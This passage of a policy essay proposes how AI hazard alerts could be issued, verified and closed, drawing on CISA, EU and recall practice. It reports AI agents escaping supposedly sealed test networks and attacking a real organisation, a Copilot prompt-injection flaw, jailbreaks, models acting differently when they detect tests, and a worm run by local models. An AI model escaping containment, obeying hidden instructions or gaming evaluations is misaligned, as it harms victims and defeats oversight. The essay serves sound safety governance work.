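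Emergency directives can also depend on agencies' own reports. After CISA issued one about Cisco firewalls in September 2025, it found that agencies had marked some devices as patched when the installed version was still vulnerable. The agencies may well have reported in good faith. CISA could catch the mistake because it knew which versions were safe.

### Europe's reporting duty

Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required software manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation and a fuller notice within 72 hours. Both go to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, what they can do about it.

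A final report describing the flaw, its severity and the fix is due within 14 days of a fix or other mitigation becoming available. This timing means a company doesn't have to guess at a remedy, but a company without one has no deadline for its final report. The report shows only that customers can install a fix, while CISA's dashboard can show whether they did. An alert system for AI would need to track both, since a warning about a shared sandbox kit is of little use until the kit's maintainers offer a safe version.

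### What makes a flaw easy to close

CISA can automate so much of this because a typical listed flaw has an identifier, a known set of affected versions and a sign that a scanner can detect. A machine can use these to find who has the flaw and check whether it is gone. The scan doesn't prove that the vendor's fix works, so someone still has to test the fix, but one test covers everyone who runs that version.

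Some AI hazards are ordinary software flaws and already fit this system. In May 2025 CISA listed a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, and gave federal agencies three weeks to fix it. The open internet connection in Irregular's test environments fits less well because it was a wrong setting, not a flaw in a specific version of a product, so nobody could have looked up a CVE number to find out who else had it. A scan could still have found it by sending a request from inside the environment. A model's willingness to attack a real target fits even less well, because no scan can detect it and someone has to test how the model behaves.

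The CVE register has begun to include flaws in AI products. In 2025 Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to a flaw that could make its Copilot assistant leak a company's data after reading an e-mail with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install or scan. The CVE entry covers only Copilot, although other assistants may also obey instructions hidden in text.

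The AI Vulnerability Database, a volunteer project, gives its own identifiers to a wider range of failures, including biased output. The standard flaw report that Longpre and Appel proposed would also help people describe the same problem consistently. Neither sets a deadline or lists organisations that must respond. It is also difficult to tell when two failures are the same flaw. A trick that works on five models could be one flaw or five, and a slightly reworded version may get past a fix that stopped the original.

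An identifier would still be useful for a hazard that no scan can detect. A shared identifier attached to one maintained description might have cleared up the confusion over which benchmark OpenAI's agents escaped from in July 2026.

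## How an AI hazard alert could be closed

An organisation that issues AI alerts would often be unable to confirm with an automated scan that a hazard is gone. Someone would have to inspect or test each developer's systems and decide how much evidence is enough to close the alert. Existing proposals for handling AI incidents would require developers to fix what went wrong, but they leave that decision largely open.

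### What existing proposals include

The September 2026 brief from GovAI comes closest to covering the whole process. Its last recommendation is to require developers to plan how they will fix failures, to follow up on whether they make the changes, and to ensure that the lessons reach the whole industry. GovAI's summary doesn't specify who would follow up or what evidence they would accept. Two other recommendations would make following up easier. Developers would have to preserve specified data, which a checker could then examine, and reporting would cover training, evaluation and internal use, where the 2026 escapes happened.

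*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes giving a government agency much more power. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours. The agency could investigate the cause and then order every relevant developer to change its safeguards, including developers that had no incident.

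In Ortega's worked example, someone uses a model to write deceptive e-mails to employees of an electricity grid. The developer phones the agency six hours after finding out. The agency later discovers that the attacker used a new jailbreak to get past a filter, and it builds a set of tests from similar inputs. Developers must run these tests before they release a model. Similar attacks are prevented, but nobody in the example checks whether the other developers ran the tests or what they did if a model failed.

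The coordination centre that Longpre and Appel proposed would at least provide a list of who should receive alerts. In 2024 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggested an independent board to find the root causes of significant incidents and recommend safety measures. Such a board would resemble the NTSB, whose recommendations most recipients don't have to follow.

In October 2026 more than 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to standardise how developers contain AI models. BetaKit reported that the body would also record and track containment failures, and that the scientists want all of them reported and eventually made public. These records would help people see which failures recur, but to close an alert, the body would also have to track how each of the other developers responded to it.

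Not everyone thinks a new body is necessary. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said days earlier that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the Act doesn't specifically require AI providers to report the results of their investigations. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign the letter and has argued that the recent incidents are mainly engineering failures. If he is right, the case for alerts is stronger, because other companies can check their own systems for the same failures and fix them.

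It isn't clear when an incident ends. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's reporting form has a field for an "end date" but doesn't define it, so a company could give the day it fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Their own form has a field for the day the system returned to normal functioning. This works for a system that broke, but a test network that was open from the day someone built it was hazardous while functioning normally. Their form also has no field for a completed repair or for the person who checked it.

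*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries partly on whether they have published official records of how they received or handled specific AI incidents. A country could meet all six of the paper's criteria for incident reporting without confirming that any developer had fixed anything.

### An alert about a test network

The alert in the table is invented, but it covers the hazard behind Anthropic's break-ins. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* says these began in "supposedly sealed-off environments".

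| Part of the alert | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Agents in a test network that its operator believes is closed may be able to reach the internet |
| Addressees | Twenty developers that test agents with cyber skills, each answering for its contractors' networks as well as its own |
| Required action | Pause these tests on any network that nobody has checked, list every test network, try to reach the internet from each one, close any path, and search a year of logs for outside connections |
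| Deadlines | One day for the pause, three days for a first reply, 14 days for everything else |
| Evidence | The list of networks, the results of each connection test, and an account of which logs the developer searched and what it found |
| Closure condition | An inspector whom the issuer has chosen finds no missing networks, cannot reach the internet from any network, and confirms that the developer has investigated every outside connection in the logs |
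| Record | Who received the alert, every answer with its date, the evidence, the inspector's name, and who accepted closure |
| Reopening triggers | A new network or contractor, a change to the network's settings or software, an outside connection in the logs, or a similar escape at another developer |

The alert describes what could happen rather than one cause, so a developer has to check its networks even if it has neither OpenAI's software flaw nor Anthropic's wrong setting.

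The pause comes first because the rest of the work takes two weeks, and agents could escape in the meantime. The pause also gives developers a reason to hurry, because they can resume testing on each network as soon as they have checked it. A developer with good records may lose only a day or two of testing.

Listing the networks is probably the hardest part, because an engineer can test a network in minutes but only if she knows it exists. The issuer should therefore also send the alert to the contractors that build test environments and ask them for their clients' names. It could then compare the contractors' answers with the developers' lists, and find developers missing from its own list.

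The connection test needs a control. If a request from inside the network never arrives at the outside server, the network may be closed, or the server may be switched off. The inspector should first send the same request from a computer with an ordinary internet connection and confirm that it arrives. She should also try several kinds of request, since a network can block web pages but allow software downloads.

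A year of logs is enough to cover a delay like the one in finding Anthropic's January break-in. The issuer should keep its own record of the alert for longer. At least five years would be suitable, which is how long the EU's Code of Practice requires companies to keep incident documents, according to the Future of Life Institute.

### Eighteen declarations and six visits

By the fourteenth day, 18 of the 20 developers have declared that they are finished. The other two have asked for more time, so their tests remain paused. The issuer records the 18 as "declared", just as the FDA calls a recall "completed" before terminating it. The issuer has enough inspectors to visit only six developers that month, so it picks six of the 18 at random.

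Four of the six organizations have done everything the alert required. Another left out a network that a contractor runs for it. The last closed an open path but searched only a month of logs, so it can't know whether an agent used the path before that month.

Two-thirds of the developers in the sample had finished. If the same is true of all 18, about 12 have met the closure condition, but an issuer that relied on the declarations would have reported that all 18 had.

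The figure of 12 is very uncertain. At most 16 of the 18 developers can have finished, because the inspectors have found two that haven't. For the lower limit, if only five had finished, a random sample of six would include at least four of them about 2% of the time. If six had finished, that would happen about 6% of the time. The usual 95% range therefore runs from six to 16, so the issuer can't tell whether a third of the developers have finished or nearly all of them.

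The issuer could instead visit the developers that worry it most, such as those with many contractors. It would probably find more faults that way, but couldn't use the result to estimate how many of the others had finished. The issuer should eventually visit all 18, so the sample mainly helps it decide how quickly to visit the rest. Two failures in six visits is a good reason to go to the other 12 soon, and to ask them in the meantime about contractors' networks and how far back they searched.

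### A hazard with no patch

Suppose the issuer sends the same developers a second alert, warning that some agents that find a way out of a test go on to attack a real organisation, as Anthropic's did. No scan can detect this behaviour, and an agent may behave well 99 times and attack on the hundredth.

The closure condition therefore has to be a rate. The alert could require each developer to show that its agent takes a severely harmful action in fewer than one in 1,000 test runs. A developer might retrain the model or add a monitor that blocks such actions, then run the tests to see whether the change worked.

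Statisticians have a shortcut for judging a clean result, called the rule of three. Suppose that an agent fails with probability *p* on each run and that the runs are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence.

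| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures that rate would cause in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

An agent that passes 3,000 runs may never fail, but the runs alone can't rule out 1,000 failures in a million uses. To support an upper limit of one failure in a million uses, a developer would need three million clean runs, about 21 times as many as Anthropic searched in July 2026. Long agent tasks are expensive to run, so for the worst hazards a developer will also need other evidence, such as evidence that a barrier holds even when the agent misbehaves.

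A rare problem can still affect many people. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The figure describes users rather than failures by the model, but if a model failed at the same rate, a test of 3,000 runs would have about a one in eight chance of finding no failures.

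Some agents will also pass by luck. If 20 developers each had an agent that failed 1% of the time and each did 300 runs, on average one would get a clean result. A developer that keeps repeating the test will eventually get 300 clean runs, even if it changes nothing. The alert should therefore set the number of runs in advance and require developers to report every attempt. If a developer sees one failure in 300 runs, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

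The rule also assumes that the runs are a fair sample of what the agent will do in use. Running one scenario 3,000 times may show that the agent behaves well in that scenario, but an agent that never attacks a fake bank in tests could still attack a real hospital. The issuer should supply varied tests and keep some secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass them.

A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test is harder to deal with. It may behave better than it would in real use, which would make a clean result mean very little. It may also behave worse, because a test can't hurt anyone. Anthropic was wary of its own simulated break-ins because of this second possibility. More runs don't help with either problem, because they only measure the model's behaviour in tests more precisely. Testers can make the tests more realistic, and developers can compare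 the results with logs of real use. If the two differ, the issuer should rely on the logs.

### Closed until something changes

A clean test result applies only to the model, tools and kind of task that were tested. If the developer gives its agent a web browser a week later, the resulting system is untested. For a behavioural hazard, the issuer should therefore close the alert for a named version and setup, and state what would reopen it.

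The monitoring guidelines from Sidhu and colleagues cover most of the information this would require. They recommend a time-stamped log of model updates, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and changes to safeguards and to the tools an agent can use. They also recommend keeping the records in a form that would reveal tampering. An inspector could compare the log with the alert's closure date to see whether the tested system was still the one in use.

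Developers change their models often, and repeating 3,000 runs after every small update would be wasteful. The issuer could accept a short test after minor changes and require the full test when a developer introduces a new model, adds a new type of tool or removes a safeguard. The issuer would have to define "minor" itself, because developers would otherwise call nearly every change minor.

New evidence should reopen an alert even if the system hasn't changed. Ortega's definition of an incident would work well as the test for reopening. If the record lists the claims that supported closure, the issuer can reopen the alert whenever an event weakens one of them. For example, the discovery of Anthropic's January break-in would have reopened any alert closed based on the company's July account.

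The evidence may come from someone other than the developer. Wei and Heim cite a study of wildlife collisions with aircraft in which one main system received most of the reports, but at least ten others also contributed. An AI alert should likewise have an address where cloud companies, victims and researchers can report that the hazard is back.

Some hazards are what Gomez and colleagues call standing conditions, which are continuing harms across a large population with no clear start or point of resolution. They tested eight criteria on ten incidents. The criteria worked reliably for distinct, severe events but were much harder to apply to psychological harm from chatbots, because no single conversation is serious enough to trigger a response.

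One proposal is to follow banks, which expect some fraud and act when losses exceed a set tolerance. For an AI hazard that is also expected to continue at some level, the alert's issuer would agree on a normal rate with the developers and respond if the rate, the severity or the group of people affected changed unusually. The companies would first have to measure the same thing. OpenAI counts users with certain mental health risk factors, while Anthropic has measured conversations in which Claude might undermine a person's control over their own life, so the two figures can't be added together.

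The danger of tolerances is that people get used to a level of harm because it is normal. In Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations, severe potential for this kind of harm appeared in fewer than one in 1,000, but the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. If the issuer had reset the tolerance every few months to match the latest figure, it might never have reacted to the rise. The issuer should keep the original baseline in the record and require somebody to justify any change to it.

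### Models that nobody can recall

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can replace the model for everyone in a day. If the developer releases the weights, other people have copies that it can't reach or even count. It can publish a safer version, but the people with copies don't have to switch to it.

Legal powers help only a little. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that authorities under the AI Act can order a recall and can also ask third parties to restrict access to the interfaces through which people use a system. Such a restriction could stop a cloud company from offering a dangerous model, but it wouldn't affect a copy on someone's laptop. Ortega leaves open-weight models for later research, but suggests that whoever hosts one might be responsible for reporting incidents.

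Smaller models can also pose the danger. Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. The worm changes its strategy as it spreads. No developer could cut off its access to a model, because it brings its own or uses one already on the computer it infects.

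An alert about a released model would therefore need to go to different recipients. The sites that distribute the model could remove it or attach a warning. Cloud companies could look for customers running it, and companies with products built on it could switch to another version or add a safeguard. The likely victims may be the most important recipients, because they can fix their own systems even if nobody can fix the model. For example, if a worm relies on a particular software flaw, patching that flaw protects a system from every copy of the worm.

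Each of these organisations can complete its own action, and the issuer can then close the alert for that organisation. The entry for the model should stay open, with a label such as "hazard remains, exposure reduced". The NTSB similarly uses public labels to acknowledge hazards that nobody has fixed.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that openness can undermine safety unless someone can monitor, evaluate and respond to misuse. For alerts, some of that work has to happen before a model is released. A developer could ask distributors and large commercial users to register an address for safety notices. Criminals wouldn't register, but honest companies that did would be told if the model they were using was faulty.

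### Alerts that would help attackers

A useful alert describes what to look for, and some readers may use that information to cause harm. The risk depends on what the alert contains. Advice to check whether a test network is closed would help an attacker very little. But a jailbreak that works on five companies' models could help an attacker within minutes, as could a question that gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

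The Frontier Model Forum writes of getting actionable information to "the right sets of actors", which suggests splitting an alert in two. Every addressee would get a short notice giving the nature of the hazard, the required action and the deadline. Only named engineers at each company would get the working example, over a secure channel, and only if they needed it for the repair.

The issuer could sometimes keep the dangerous inputs on its own server, run them against each developer's model and report only how many succeeded. The developer would learn whether its model had the flaw without receiving a collection of working attacks. Without examples, the flaw would be harder to fix, so the issuer might have to release a few to any developer whose model failed.

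Developers' responses to an alert can be as sensitive as the alert itself, because attackers could use a list of developers that haven't fixed a jailbreak to choose which models to attack. The issuer should keep the names confidential while the hazard is open and publish only totals, for example that 14 of 20 developers have closed it. It can publish the names later, when they are useful for holding companies to account and much less useful to criminals.

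Secrecy also causes problems. A small company may not qualify for the restricted version of an alert and may not be able to find the flaw from the short one. Outside researchers can't test a repair if they don't know what it was supposed to stop. A developer embarrassed by a hazard will often find reasons to think the details are dangerous. In their letter, the scientists asked that incidents "eventually" become public, which would allow too much delay. The alert should include a publication date, which the issuer could postpone only by giving a written reason.

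An AI agent with internet access can read a public alert, and a developer may later train a model on it. Other agents might learn what to try from a detailed account of how agents escaped from a test. Nobody has shown that this has happened. The possibility is a good reason to leave the exact commands out of the public version, but not to keep the 2026 accounts secret.

### Who could check

A regulator has the clearest advantage because it can require access to a developer's premises. New York may soon have parts of such a system. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that large developers must register with the state by January 1, 2027, and that a new centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in funding, will independently evaluate advanced AI systems. The centre will also help DIGIT, the state's AI office, review developers' safety frameworks. It could run the tests for a behavioural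 alert too, though that isn't among its announced duties.

The difficulty is that a regulator can also punish what it finds. Wei and Heim observe that few systems both help people learn from failures and hold companies responsible for them, because each goal calls for a different design. A developer that expects a fine, which in New York can reach $3 million for a repeated violation, will let its lawyers write the answer to an alert. One solution is to separate the two jobs by having the evaluation centre check repairs and tell the regulator only whether each developer has met the closure condition. The centre would share more only if it found that a developer had lied or refused to act.

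Auditors will probably be available before most regulators have enough engineers. According to Tam, in *United States*, Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and Congress is considering federal audits. But a yearly audit is too slow for an alert with a 14-day deadline. The developer also usually chooses and pays the auditor, who may want the contract renewed. Auditors would be more useful for checking again, months later, whether repairs are still in place.

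Peers, like INPO's borrowed inspectors, know the most about the work. But AI companies are rivals, and peers who inspect each other have reasons to be lenient. They would probably be most useful helping to write the tests and joining inspections of contractors' networks, where there are fewer secrets to see.

The best choice depends on the hazard. For the open network, the issuer could hire technicians who work for none of the developers, since the test is simple and the main requirement is independence. A behavioural test needs people who understand how models respond to being tested, and few of them work outside the developers. A public evaluation centre could employ some of these people and lend them to several issuers.

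The issuer should always choose the checker, and the terms of the check should cover the repair, which OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood Research left out. The people who built a system shouldn't certify it. A contractor such as Irregular could give the issuer a list of its test environments and help to close them, but someone else should try to get out of them.
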